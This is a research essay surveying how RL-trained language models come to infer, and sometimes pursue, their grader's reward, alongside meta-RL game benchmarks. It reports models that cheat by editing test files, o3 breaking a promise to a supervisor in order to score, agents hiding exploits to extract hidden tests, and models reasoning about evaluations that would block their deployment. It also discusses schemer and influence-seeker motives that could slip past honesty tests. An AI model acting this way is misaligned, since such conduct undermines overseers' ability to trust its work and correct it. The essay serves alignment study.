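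Two models that Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks provided a more independent check. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues found that the gap for comprehensions and loops, averaged over the three rivals, was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. This matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly.

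The synthetic documents never mentioned editing test files. If the models had learned only to edit test files, they would have had little reason to switch from loops to comprehensions when their beliefs about the grader changed. The result suggests that learning to cheat had made them more responsive to the grader in general.

### Did the models weigh both sides?

Better recall of the documents doesn't seem to explain the growing gap. When asked directly, every checkpoint could name the grader's preference almost perfectly, and recall of the rival's preference was also high and didn't change systematically during training. However, the late checkpoint brought up the documents' claims more often than the early one when reasoning about coding tasks, even when both reasoned for the same length of time. Højmark and colleagues accept that this more frequent use of the claims explains part of the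 gap.

A more serious problem is that when the models mentioned the documents while coding, they almost always mentioned the grader and hardly ever its rival. A model that recalls only that graders like single quotes could still infer that users like them too, so the contrast would not have ruled out belief transfer. The researchers reran the analysis on responses whose reasoning recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The gap still grew, but this filter also keeps responses that mention only the grader, and it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses in each of ten tests.

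The honesty experiment is less open to this objection, because the supervisor's wish is in the prompt. The model has made a promise to that supervisor, so it can't easily conclude that the supervisor would like the promise broken. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures, but breaks the promise anyway because it expects its score to depend on the tests.

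The evidence for a trend comes from one training run of an old model, and mostly from short tasks. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the rates don't describe the released o3. The finetuning could have changed the models in unintended ways, although side effects that were the same at every checkpoint would not produce a growing gap.

### Signs of grader awareness in newer models

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which Højmark and colleagues summarize, a monitor that reads the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading in those episodes. Counting only the episodes in which a model writes about its grader can therefore understate how often it represents one.

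A model can expect to be graded and still do exactly what the user asked, so awareness of a grader does not imply reward-seeking. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that most of the awareness it detected looked like a passive belief, though in some cases the model seemed to be acting deliberately to satisfy a grader. When researchers suppressed the activations associated with this awareness, the model earned less reward in training environments with a high risk of cheating. Its behaviour changed mostly in superficial ways, such as showing fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. This is causal evidence that the representation affects behaviour, but not that it leads to serious misconduct.

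### How an agent learns about its grader

A model that can't see the reward has to get its beliefs about the grader from somewhere else. In the number game, the evidence is in the prompt. GPT-5.2 remembered Django's `edit_only` parameter, and contrastive finetuning supplies a belief through documents. An agent can also search its environment, which reveals part of the reward function if the search succeeds. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints that could run commands searched for grading scripts or similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of runs. In a 2026 evaluation by the research organization METR, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

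When a model can find no information about the grading criteria, it may speculate about them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that o3 reasoned increasingly about rewards and oversight during its capabilities training, in both capability and alignment tests. In one test, this happened even though the total length of o3's reasoning stayed roughly constant. They saw a similar rise in more recent training runs. Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use, confirmed in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

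Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that a model can reason at length about its grader and still be wrong. For example, it may recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obedience, when the right answer is to refuse a dangerous instruction.

In classic meta-RL, the agent would soon use its rewards to correct a mistake like that. A coding agent can't if its tests run only once, after its last action. It is like the bandit agent that keeps pulling the wrong arm because it can't see its payouts.

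The models in the finetuning experiments also received no corrective reward during the task, so they kept acting on the false claims in their documents.

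## Training language-model agents on withheld task variables

An agent that gets several attempts at a task and sees how each one ends can correct a wrong belief about the task. Ordinary agentic RL treats each attempt separately, so it gives the agent little practice at this. Several research teams have therefore trained language models with the trial structure of *RL²*, using the transcript or notes as memory and rewarding a whole series of attempts. LatentGym also varies how much the prompt states about the task, so it comes closest of these experiments to directly comparing stated and hidden tasks.

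### Ten games with a shared pattern

In LatentGym's number game, the agent has to find a whole number between 1 and 1,000. After each guess, it learns whether the number is higher, lower or correct. A correct guess on turn t earns 1 − 0.02t, and an agent that misses with all 30 guesses earns nothing. The agent plays ten games in a row, with the earlier games still in its context. In one version, all ten numbers come from a set of three, such as 592, 781 and 926. The set is the hidden task variable z, and the ten games form one trial. The number in each game is also hidden, but it applies only to that game.

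Binary search, which halves the remaining range with every guess, takes about nine guesses on average and earns 0.82 per game. An agent that knows the set can start with the middle number and needs at most two guesses, so it earns an average of 0.97 per game. The value of information about the set is therefore about 0.15 per game.

Evidence for the pattern builds up quickly. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the numbers come from a set of three, and otherwise expects independent draws from the full range. In one run, the first five numbers were 781, 592, 926, 592 and 926. The first three are all different, which lowers the pattern's probability to 0.2%. The fourth is a repeat, which has a 3 in 1,000 chance without the pattern and is certain with it, so it raises the probability to 43%. The second repeat raises it to 99.6%.

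Mittal and colleagues wrote three prompts for each game. The first gives only the rules. The second adds a hint that the numbers "might follow a pattern". The third, which they call full information, explains that every number comes from a set of three but doesn't list the set, which leaves about 166 million possibilities. How much the full prompt reveals depends on the game. In one version of Wordle it states the exact property the secret words share, while in Hangman it says only that the words share a property and gives a few examples, such as the same starting letter.

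They also varied whether the agent learns the correct answer after each game or, as in standard feedback, only how well it did. Revealing the answer makes no difference after the agent solves a number game, because its last guess was the answer. It matters more in the bandit game, where the agent tests five coloured buttons and then names the one it thinks pays best. With standard feedback, a wrong choice rules out only that button, so any of the other four could be the answer.

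### How earlier models failed

Mittal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all weaker than today's best models. Without a hint, the models often treated each game as if it were the first. In the run above, GPT-4o opened every number game with the midpoint of the range and used 56 guesses in the last seven games. It would have needed 13 if it had tried the three numbers it had already found, starting with 781.

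Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that this can look reasonable, since a well-instructed agent shouldn't invent hidden assumptions. But testing the assumption would have barely slowed GPT-4o's search, because opening with 592 instead of 500 still eliminates at least 40% of the range and sometimes wins immediately.

A hint did not reliably help. In a version where the stated range was 365 to 10,365, Gemini noted before the tenth game that all the earlier numbers lay between 1,461 and 2,278, but still opened with 5,365. In the secretary game, values appear one at a time and the agent has to stop at the highest. The highest value was always above 0.6 and the others were always below 0.6, but Claude looked for a pattern in where the highest value appeared in the sequence. When the ninth round opened with a winning 0.70, Claude passed on it and scored 0.13.

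In some runs, the full description led to a lower score than the hint.

| Model | Hidden pattern | Total score with the hint | Total score with the full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The highest value appears one place later each round | 5.93 | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The best button alternates between red and purple | 6.65 | 4.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Every word puzzle has a shortest solution through "cork" | 4.85 | 2.63 |

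GPT-4o made a similar mistake in a number game with two separate ranges. It had correctly worked out that the answer was either between 2,501 and 3,000 or between about 5,900 and 6,400. The answer was 2,805. GPT-4o guessed 2,750, learned that the answer was higher, and moved to the upper range, although half of the lower range was still possible. It spent most of its guesses there and then guessed 2,750 again on its last turn.

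Mittal and colleagues conclude that a model needs to know both what a description means and how strongly to rely on it. The examples support this, but they are individual runs chosen as illustrations from conditions with only five runs each, so they don't show how often a fuller description does harm. The runs also differed by luck. In the run with the hint, Claude happened to find purple in the second game. In the run with the full description, it picked the wrong button in the second and fourth games, and standard feedback never revealed that purple was the answer. Claude knew that the best colour changed predictably but had no example of the second colour.

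### Paying for the whole series

Mittal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in two ways. In single-task RL, the model played one game at a time and its reward was the score in that game. In cross-task RL, it played ten games with a shared pattern and its reward was the total score. Both used GRPO, standard feedback and the prompt with the hint. The table gives the average total score over ten games for models trained separately on each game.

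| Game | Before training | Single-task RL | Cross-task RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.23 | 3.36 | 5.78 |
| Mastermind | 4.32 | 5.12 | 7.13 |
| Hangman | 3.47 | 5.53 | 6.48 |
| Word ladder | 5.35 | 8.80 | 9.20 |
| Secretary | 4.58 | 7.07 | 7.60 |
| Wordle | 2.54 | 3.26 | 6.23 |

Cross-task RL outperformed single-task RL in every game, but the comparison favoured it. Both ran for about 1,000 training steps, with 2,560 games per step in cross-task RL and 256 in single-task RL. The single-task model had also never been trained with a transcript of earlier games in its context, so the transcript may have distracted it in the test.

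The change within a trial is better evidence of adaptation, because extra practice should help in the first game as well as the last. In number guessing, the cross-task model's score rose by 75% from the first game to the last, while the single-task model's fell by 11%. The cross-task model still played poorly, totalling 5.78 when a perfect binary search that ignored the pattern would have totalled about 8 on the same mix of games. Much of the difference between the two trained models could therefore come from how well they searched.

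A model trained on four games at once did better. It totalled 7.92 in number guessing and averaged 0.86 in the last game, compared with 0.67 for the single-task version. A perfect binary search earns 0.82, and a model can beat that on average only by using information from the earlier games or by having learned in training which numbers are likely.

Tests on new patterns help rule out that second explanation. When Mittal and colleagues tested the models from the table on a pattern missing from training, cross-task RL still beat single-task RL in five of the six games, and by 26% on average across all six. The exception was the secretary game, where neither kind of training made much difference.

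They also left one game out of training and tested the model on it. The trained model beat the untrained one in all four games they tried, by 14% on average, with gains ranging from 2% in the secretary game to 21% in Hangman. This test had no single-task model for comparison, so some of the 14% may come from general practice at text games, such as learning to give valid answers. In number guessing, the trained model's score still fell by 9% between the first game and the last, so any skill at finding patterns carried over only weakly.

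### Swapping agents halfway

An agent can fail to adapt because it gathers too little information or because it uses what it has poorly. Mittal and colleagues separated these causes by having a second agent inherit the transcript after two, four, six or eight games and play the rest of the trial. They measured exploration by varying the starting agent while keeping the finishing agent the same, and exploitation by giving different finishing agents a transcript from the same starting agent.

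| Game | Gain from starting with the cross-task agent | Gain from finishing with the cross-task agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 0.7% to 17.4% | 13.0% to 30.1% |
| Hangman | 20.2% to 61.6% | 5.8% to 33.8% |
| Secretary | 8.6% to 39.9% | 12.1% to 32.7% |
| Word ladder | −1.6% to 0.7% | 1.4% to 3.7% |

The finishing agent mattered more in number guessing, and the starting agent usually mattered more in Hangman. But playing skill affects both measures. A better player leaves more solved games in the transcript, and each solved game reveals an answer, so the starting agent can help without deliberately seeking information. A better player would also finish more strongly from any transcript. Running the finishing agents without the transcript would show how much of their advantage depended on it.

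### Training with less information

Mittal and colleagues also trained 12 models on four games, varying the prompt and the feedback, and tested each model under every combination of the hint, the full description and the two kinds of feedback. Models trained with standard feedback averaged 9.04 when the answers were revealed at test time and 8.90 when they weren't. Models trained with the answers revealed averaged 8.94 and 8.43, so withholding the answers lowered their scores more.

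The prompt had a similar but smaller effect. Models trained with the full description scored 0.36 points lower when they got only the hint, while models trained with the hint did about equally well with either prompt. So an agent that trains with less information seems to depend less on getting it later. But all the training prompts mentioned a pattern, and in the number game none of them listed the three numbers. The experiment has no condition in which the agent receives z itself, as it would in multi-task RL.

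### Three attempts at one task

Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at the same task. Their method, LaMer, has the model write a short reflection after each failure and read it before trying again. Earlier attempts also get credit for later success, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. If the model fails twice and then succeeds, its actions in the first attempt get credit of 0.6² = 0.36, ignoring the discount within an attempt. Ordinary RL would give those actions no credit, even if they had uncovered the information that made the success possible.

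The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the best ordinary RL method in their tests. Both used the same number of attempts per training update.

| Task | Hidden at the start | GiGPO, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Nothing | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | Positions of the mines | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
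| WebShop | The shop's products | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

LaMer did worse on the first attempt in Minesweeper and WebShop and much better on later attempts. One would expect this from an agent that gives up some immediate reward for information, although weaker basic play could also lower the first score.

In WebShop, the request specifies the product, colour, size and maximum price, so the agent knows its goal but not what the shop sells. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, nothing is hidden, because the whole board is visible and the prompt explains the rules. LaMer's gain of 11.8 points on Sokoban must therefore come from learning from failed plans, so its gains elsewhere can't all be assumed to come from inferring a hidden variable.

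ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, was used to test whether the skill carries over to kinds of chore the agent has not practised. The agent reads an instruction such as "put a mug in desk" and has to find the object. After training on four other kinds of chore, the LaMer agent succeeded in 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling something, compared with 58.1% for the agent trained with ordinary RL.

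LaMer's agent did better when it kept only its reflections in memory than when it also kept the full record of its attempts. In Minesweeper, its success rate was 80.5% with reflections alone and 74.4% with both.

### New games after training

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* introduced ORBIT, which trains a model on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, blackjack and rock-paper-scissors, then tests transfer on two games the model has never played. The agent gets three attempts at each task and one point for each success, and it isn't instructed to reflect.

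In the maze, the hidden variable is the map. The agent sees only the squares next to it and can make nine moves per attempt. In Mastermind, the hidden variable is a secret code, and the agent gets three guesses per attempt. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on its third attempt.

| New game | Before training | RL on single attempts | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
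| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

The contrast is clearest in Mastermind. An agent gets three guesses per attempt and will seldom find the code if it ignores its earlier attempts. By combining the clues from all three attempts, it can use nine guesses. RL on single attempts did not reward the model for combining clues across attempts.

In the maze, ordinary RL produced much of the same improvement as ORBIT. After a failed first attempt, the untrained model visited 1.6 new squares on its second attempt, the RL model 4.1 and the ORBIT model 4.7. The model therefore learned most of what it needed to explore new squares from training on single attempts, at least in a game where it can see where it has been.

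Larger models gained more from ORBIT. As model size increased from 4 to 14 billion parameters, success on the third attempt rose more than success on the first, and the largest model matched GPT-5.2. The size comparison used each model's best checkpoint by third-attempt score, so it somewhat overstates the results a developer would get without choosing checkpoints this way.

### An opponent's strategy as the hidden variable

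The hidden variable can also be another player's strategy. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to play three games in a row against an opponent whose strategy it had to infer. In noughts and crosses, the opponents included random players, players with favourite patterns and programs that search ahead. In Kuhn poker, which is played with three cards, the opponents ranged from cautious to aggressive.

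MAGE rewards improvement. If Rₙ is the result of game n, the reward for that game is Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁, with R₀ = 0. Over three games these rewards add up to

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃,

so the total depends only on the last game, and the agent can lose the first two while it studies its opponent. In practice, a discount on later games leaves the first game some weight. ORBIT, by contrast, counts a win in any attempt equally.

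The training system also uses the opponent's identity, which the agent never receives. If GRPO or a similar method compared an attempt against a random player with one against a strong player, the difference in results would be mostly due to the opponents. MAGE therefore compares attempts against the same type of opponent. Mixing the types lowered success in noughts and crosses from 67.2% to 54.7%.

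| Task | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 41.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| WebShop | 79.7% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 71.9% | 68.8% | 77.3% |

In Kuhn poker, MAGE and ordinary RL both reached what Yang and colleagues describe as the theoretical limit, so inferring the opponent's style brought no measurable benefit there. The noughts and crosses result is more favourable, but it comes from games against one search program, and an agent could improve against that program by learning to play well in general. A stronger test would swap the opponent without warning and check whether the agent kept using the strategy that had worked against the old one.

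The scores also depend heavily on the setup. LaMer reached 89.1% on WebShop in Jiang and colleagues' own experiments but 70.3% in these, where it did worse than GiGPO. Training across attempts evidently does not guarantee an advantage.

Still, the results broadly agree that models learned to use earlier attempts when training rewarded them for it, and that practice on isolated attempts did not reliably teach them to. The evidence comes from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters playing simple games, mostly with three to ten attempts. Much larger models may learn the skill in other ways.

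### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that Chollet (2026) introduced in March, tests much larger models on games that hide both the goal and the rules. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions at each step. It has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels of increasing difficulty, and what the agent discovers on one level can help it on the next, much as AdA's discoveries helped it on later attempts.

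The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number people needed when they first saw the game. An agent gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as those people did. An agent that eventually wins by trying everything therefore scores poorly.

The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark. Some later models finished a level without working out the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these models could not use their success on one level to choose the right actions afterwards. This resembles the failures in LatentGym, where models had the evidence in their transcripts but didn't act on it.

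Scores then rose quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Below 1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The September figure comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December figure from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. They are not directly comparable because the models had different kinds of memory. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes a standard harness, which carries forward notes the model selects, from a provider adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra used the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra used the adapter.

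Memory alone can make a large difference. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense its context instead of losing it. GPT-5.6 Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first. Its weights were the same, so it could already work out the game but had been losing what it learned.

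Zeng and colleagues built the inference into the harness. Their system, Schema, has the model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. The program is an explicit hypothesis about z, and a failed prediction shows that it needs revision. Schema reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, although it reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) also raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with an agent system called AVO.

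These results show that current models can infer an unstated goal and unfamiliar rules during a trial when given suitable memory. The ability could have come from training on linked attempts, as in ORBIT, or from general skill at reasoning and programming, and the results don't show which. An experiment that would help separate these explanations is to train two copies of a large model on the same games, one with linked attempts and one with isolated attempts, and then test both on ARC-AGI-3 with the same memory.

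## Whether stated tasks break the comparison with meta-RL

Meta-RL may be the wrong comparison for language-model agents altogether. The argument for this view has four steps:

1. Meta-RL trains an agent to infer its task during an episode, because the task is hidden and the reward depends on it.
2. Language-model agents receive their task in words.
3. Their training therefore offers little reward for inferring it.
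4. Meta-RL is therefore a poor guide to what that training produces.

Each step is partly right, but together they support a narrower conclusion than the last one suggests.

### Hidden tasks and inference

The claim about meta-RL follows from basic POMDP theory, because an agent that can't see z does best by using its history. However, training does not always find the best policy. In the grid world with the coloured buses, two methods never learned to explore, although the bus routes were hidden and useful to know. The word "task" also has to cover more than the goal, because AdA could see its goal and still improved over repeated attempts. With those two qualifications, the claim is sound. When any useful part of z is hidden, including the dynamics, an agent can earn more reward by inferring it.

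### Receiving the task in words

A clear instruction can put a language-model agent in nearly the same position as a multi-task policy that receives the task variable z. A WebShop request, for example, leaves the agent little to infer about the goal. The model has also learned most of what the words mean from pretraining.

But z contains more than the instruction states. The agent doesn't know the repository at first, users leave out requirements, and OpenAI's audit found tests with unstated criteria in about 15% of SWE-Bench Verified. Developers who train with simulated users deliberately withhold the user's intent from the agent. Instructions therefore specify some tasks almost completely and others only in part, and audits of public benchmarks can't show how common each kind is in private training data.

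### How much inference pays

Suppose 85% of coding tasks have complete instructions and 15% have an unstated criterion that the agent could infer from clues in the project's files. An agent that ignores the clues passes 30% of the incomplete tasks, and one that uses them passes 70%. Using the clues therefore raises the average pass rate across all tasks by 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06, which is small compared with the benefit of learning to program.

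The average understates the effect on training. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a task that every attempt passes provides no training signal. As the agent gets better at programming, it passes more of the tasks with complete instructions every time, and the tasks with incomplete instructions supply a growing share of the signal, or all of it if the agent always passes the others. Developers can counter this by replacing mastered tasks with harder ones that also have complete instructions.

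An unstated criterion can teach an agent to infer the task only if the agent can find evidence of that criterion. In the pylint task, for example, the agent could not have inferred the function name. The audit figures therefore measure how often instructions are incomplete, and overstate how often training rewards an agent for inferring what is missing.

### What meta-RL can predict

The best reason to distrust the comparison is that ordinary agentic RL lacks the repeated attempts and visible rewards of classic meta-RL, even when something is hidden. In the ORBIT and LatentGym experiments, RL on isolated attempts did not reliably teach models to use what they had learned in earlier attempts.

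Agents can still learn to infer hidden facts from files, error messages and users' replies. CodeScout learned to search unfamiliar repositories without seeing any reward during the search. Meta-RL is therefore a poor guide to how these agents learn from reward over several attempts, but a better guide to how they gather information within an attempt.

### Ability and motive

All four steps concern the agent's ability to work out what the task is. Many of the arguments that borrow from meta-RL concern its motive, or what it does with that conclusion. Being able to estimate the grading criteria is different from doing what they reward even when the agent knows that the user wants something else.

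Skill at inferring what a user or grader wants does not imply reward-seeking, or vice versa. An assistant that practises with simulated users may become very good at finding out what they want and use that skill only to help them. A reward-seeking model may misjudge its grader, as did the models that recognized a safety test but thought obedience would earn the reward.

In classic meta-RL, pursuing reward is hard to separate from doing what the designers want, because the reward is often the agent's only evidence of what they want. A simulated cheetah that infers the target speed from its rewards and then runs at that speed is doing what its designers intended. Written instructions are a second source of evidence, and they can conflict with the reward. Stating the task therefore reduces the need for inference, but it also allows an agent to choose the reward over the instruction.

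Suppose the invoice issue now gives 28 February as the due date for an invoice from 31 January, and the reward-seeker knows what the test expects.

| Training case | Instruction-follower | Reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Words and reward agree: the test expects 28 February | Writes 28 February, reward 1 | Writes 28 February, reward 1 |
| Words and reward conflict: the test expects 3 March | Writes 28 February, reward 0 | Writes 3 March, reward 1 |

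When the stated task matches what is rewarded, RL favours neither agent, and adding more such tasks does not help. Højmark and colleagues warn that even a wider range of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts its graders scores well on every task. The two agents behave differently when the stated task and the reward conflict, and RL then reinforces the reward-seeker. The misleading prompts that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro are real examples of this conflict.

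The conflict can arise without a hidden task. The agent could read both the issue and the test and still have to choose between them. Even if the four-step argument were correct, it would not rule out training that produces reward-seekers.

### The behavioural selection model

A more direct way to predict motives is to ask which ones would cause their own reinforcement. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts with cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence its actions. RL strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions predicted to bring about some outcome X. The paper uses the term only to summarize how the model behaves, without claiming that the network contains a separate part for wanting things.

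Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph for a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. The agent's actions affect both numbers, and the resulting reward determines which patterns still influence the model after training. To judge a motivation, they find its goal on the graph and ask whether pursuing that goal would raise the reward. An agent that wants to pass only the correct tests does well, but if some tests are wrong, it could score higher by passing those too.

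Three kinds of motivation earn the maximum reward in this simple model:

- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something closely tied to being reinforced.
- Schemers want something that they could obtain later if they kept their influence, such as long-term power, and pursue reward as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives, perhaps one for each type of grader, that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

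If the reward is flawed, an agent that does what its developers intended will not earn the maximum reward. Training could still be most likely to produce such an agent, because RL does not optimize a model completely. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their method to Bayes' rule, treating reinforcement as the evidence and everything else as part of the prior. Simplicity might favour one general goal, speed might favour habits that need little reasoning, and pretraining might favour the character that developers describe. These considerations point in different directions, so the method is more reliable for listing candidates than for ranking them.

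Readers questioned parts of the prior. Mallen and Shlegeris mention counting arguments, which favour schemers because a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming. One commenter replied that such arguments are invalid unless they account for how neural networks learn. Another expected the first dangerous systems to be far from optimal, which would make the prior more important than the causal graph. A third pointed out that the model leaves out reflection, which might lead a capable system to revise its own motives. Mallen and Shlegeris note that the order of training could matter, since an AI punished early for a cheat may never try a subtler version that would have worked.

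The causal graph also suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training instructions to match what the grader rewards. If the invoice test checks for 3 March, they could ask for 3 March during training, so that a model can follow the instructions and still earn the full reward. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial solution, because models trained this way can still generalize badly.

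### Other things an agent could seek

The reward-seeker in the table is one kind of fitness-seeker. Redwood Research distinguishes an agent that wants reward for the whole episode from one that chooses each action for the return from that action onwards. A coding agent usually gets a single reward at the end, so with γ = 1 the return of every action equals that reward, and the two agents behave identically throughout training. They could behave differently if developers scored each action separately.

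An influence-seeker wants to keep shaping the model's behaviour after training, even if that means getting less reward. Developers could try to expose a reward-seeker with an honest test, which truthfully offers a high reward for bad behaviour. A reward-seeker would accept the offer, but an influence-seeker would decline because it would expect the developers to train the behaviour away. Removing the agents that fail such tests could therefore leave influence-seekers behind. The test also works only if the model believes the offer.

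Redwood Research presents these as idealized types and considers it far from certain that any will arise, partly because inoculation prompting can help the intended motives compete. The examples still show that a good training score is weak evidence of motive, since several motives can produce exactly the same behaviour.

### The toy scaling study

The behavioural selection model does not specify how much training it would take for reward-seeking to spread. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this with a few equations. Let p be the probability that a model reasons about reward during an attempt, S its average score when it does, and L its average score when it doesn't. The expected reward is

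pS + (1 − p)L.

If S is larger than L, RL raises p. But suppose p starts at 0.001, with S = 0.6 and L = 0.4. Then 999 of every 1,000 attempts use the direct approach, and this practice may raise L to the level of S before p has risen much. Once L equals S, RL no longer raises p.

Training on more environments can change the outcome. The main example assumes that the habit of reasoning about reward transfers between environments, while direct skills hardly transfer. Every environment then helps to raise p everywhere, but the model has to learn each direct skill separately. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to prevail over direct skills, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot. Simulations with varied environments gave similar results, provided that reasoning about reward helped on average and transferred at least as well as direct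 skills.

These results are about equations rather than trained language models. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the rule that getting better at doing a task directly never helps an attempt that reasons about reward. Relaxing that rule would make reward-seeking more likely. However, a commenter noted that the equations include no penalty for either strategy. The essay proposes testing the equations on small language models in which researchers can measure or set each quantity.

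The study mostly compares one general strategy, reasoning about reward, with skills that work in a single environment. It leaves out another general strategy, following instructions, which works wherever the instructions are accurate. In a varied set of tasks with accurate instructions, reasoning about the grader might add nothing to the score, in which case S would not exceed L. The same commenter made the related point that arithmetic is useful in many environments but is not reward-seeking. The scaling result therefore supports worrying about varied training with flawed graders more than about varied training in general.

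### Demand characteristics

RL can reinforce reasoning about reward only if the model sometimes produces it, and *Physics of RL* takes the initial probability of such reasoning as given. Another argument is that this probability comes from pretraining. In psychology, demand characteristics are cues that let participants guess an experiment's purpose, which leads them to behave as they think the experimenters want. Language models are trained on text about reward models and alignment tests, and may similarly recognize when they are being graded. When guessing the criteria raises the score, RL reinforces the guessing, even if the model has no goal of its own.

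On this account, the grading criteria are a hidden task variable, and pretraining supplies the agent's prior belief about them. This explains how an agent could get better at inferring its reward function without seeing any reward during the task, but it does not establish that the agent values reward.

Evidence from o3 partly fits this account. Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI measured how often the model, when given an alignment test, mentioned that it might be in one. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during capabilities training, which included no alignment tasks. They looked for signs that the model had adopted a malicious persona and found none.

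Another of their tests suggests that cues are only part of the explanation. They told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. The model's reasoning about evaluation increased over training only in the first version. Both versions announced an evaluation, so that cue cannot explain the difference. The model may have responded to the incentive, or the first version may have looked more like alignment tests it had read about.

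It is also unclear whether the reasoning would stop when nobody is grading. If cues trigger it, a credible assurance that no grader is present should reduce it, but a model that is protecting some goal might continue anyway. It is hard to give an assurance that a model will believe. For example, o3 dismissed a warning in its prompt as a bluff.

### When following the words is simplest

Clear and accurate instructions may make reward-seeking pointless. Suppose the words and the reward conflict in a share ε of tasks. A competent instruction-follower earns 1 − ε on average. A reward-seeker that guesses the criteria correctly with probability a earns a. Following the words is better whenever

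1 − a > ε,

that is, when the reward-seeker's guesses are wrong more often than the instructions are. With ε = 0.02 and a = 0.95, the instruction-follower earns 0.98 and the reward-seeker 0.95.

A more careful reward-seeker would treat the instruction as its best evidence about the grader and depart from it only after finding a clear sign that the two conflict. If it found such a sign in half of the conflicting tasks, it would earn 0.99. It would then have an advantage in one task in a hundred, but it would also spend time looking for signs in all the others. If the instructions were always accurate, it would gain nothing by looking.

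Incomplete instructions mainly train an agent's ability to infer the task, while inaccurate ones can train a motive to pursue reward. If an issue doesn't say how to handle 31 January, the agent has a reason to find out and can do so without disobeying anyone. If the issue asks for 28 February but the test passes only for 3 March, training rewards the agent for ignoring the user.

What a model learns may also depend on its habits at the start of RL. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer process in which the strategies a model tries first can determine what it ends up learning. A model that already follows instructions might keep doing so if reward-seeking would score only slightly better.

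The forum essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that much of the bad behaviour in everyday use is reflex left over from training. The author finds that Claude Opus readily acknowledges that a user dislikes a habit but is nearly impossible to stop from repeating it. A model that was flexibly pursuing approval would change its behaviour. One of the researchers behind the o3 studies replied that the contrastive experiments show models adapting to what they believe the grader wants, and that models often cheat in ordinary coding work too. The essay's author already accepted that models adapt in this way, so the two mainly disagree about how far this adaptation extends beyond settings that resemble training.

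Another commenter suggested that complex rubrics and realistic prompts make a grader hard to predict, so the easiest way to score well is to do what a user would reasonably want. This is plausible, and it would mean that better graders reduce both the opportunity for reward-seeking and its benefit. But the grader gap in o3 grew during training, even though Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful cheating in the training environments stayed very rare. A model can apparently become more responsive to its grader while earning most of its reward without cheating.

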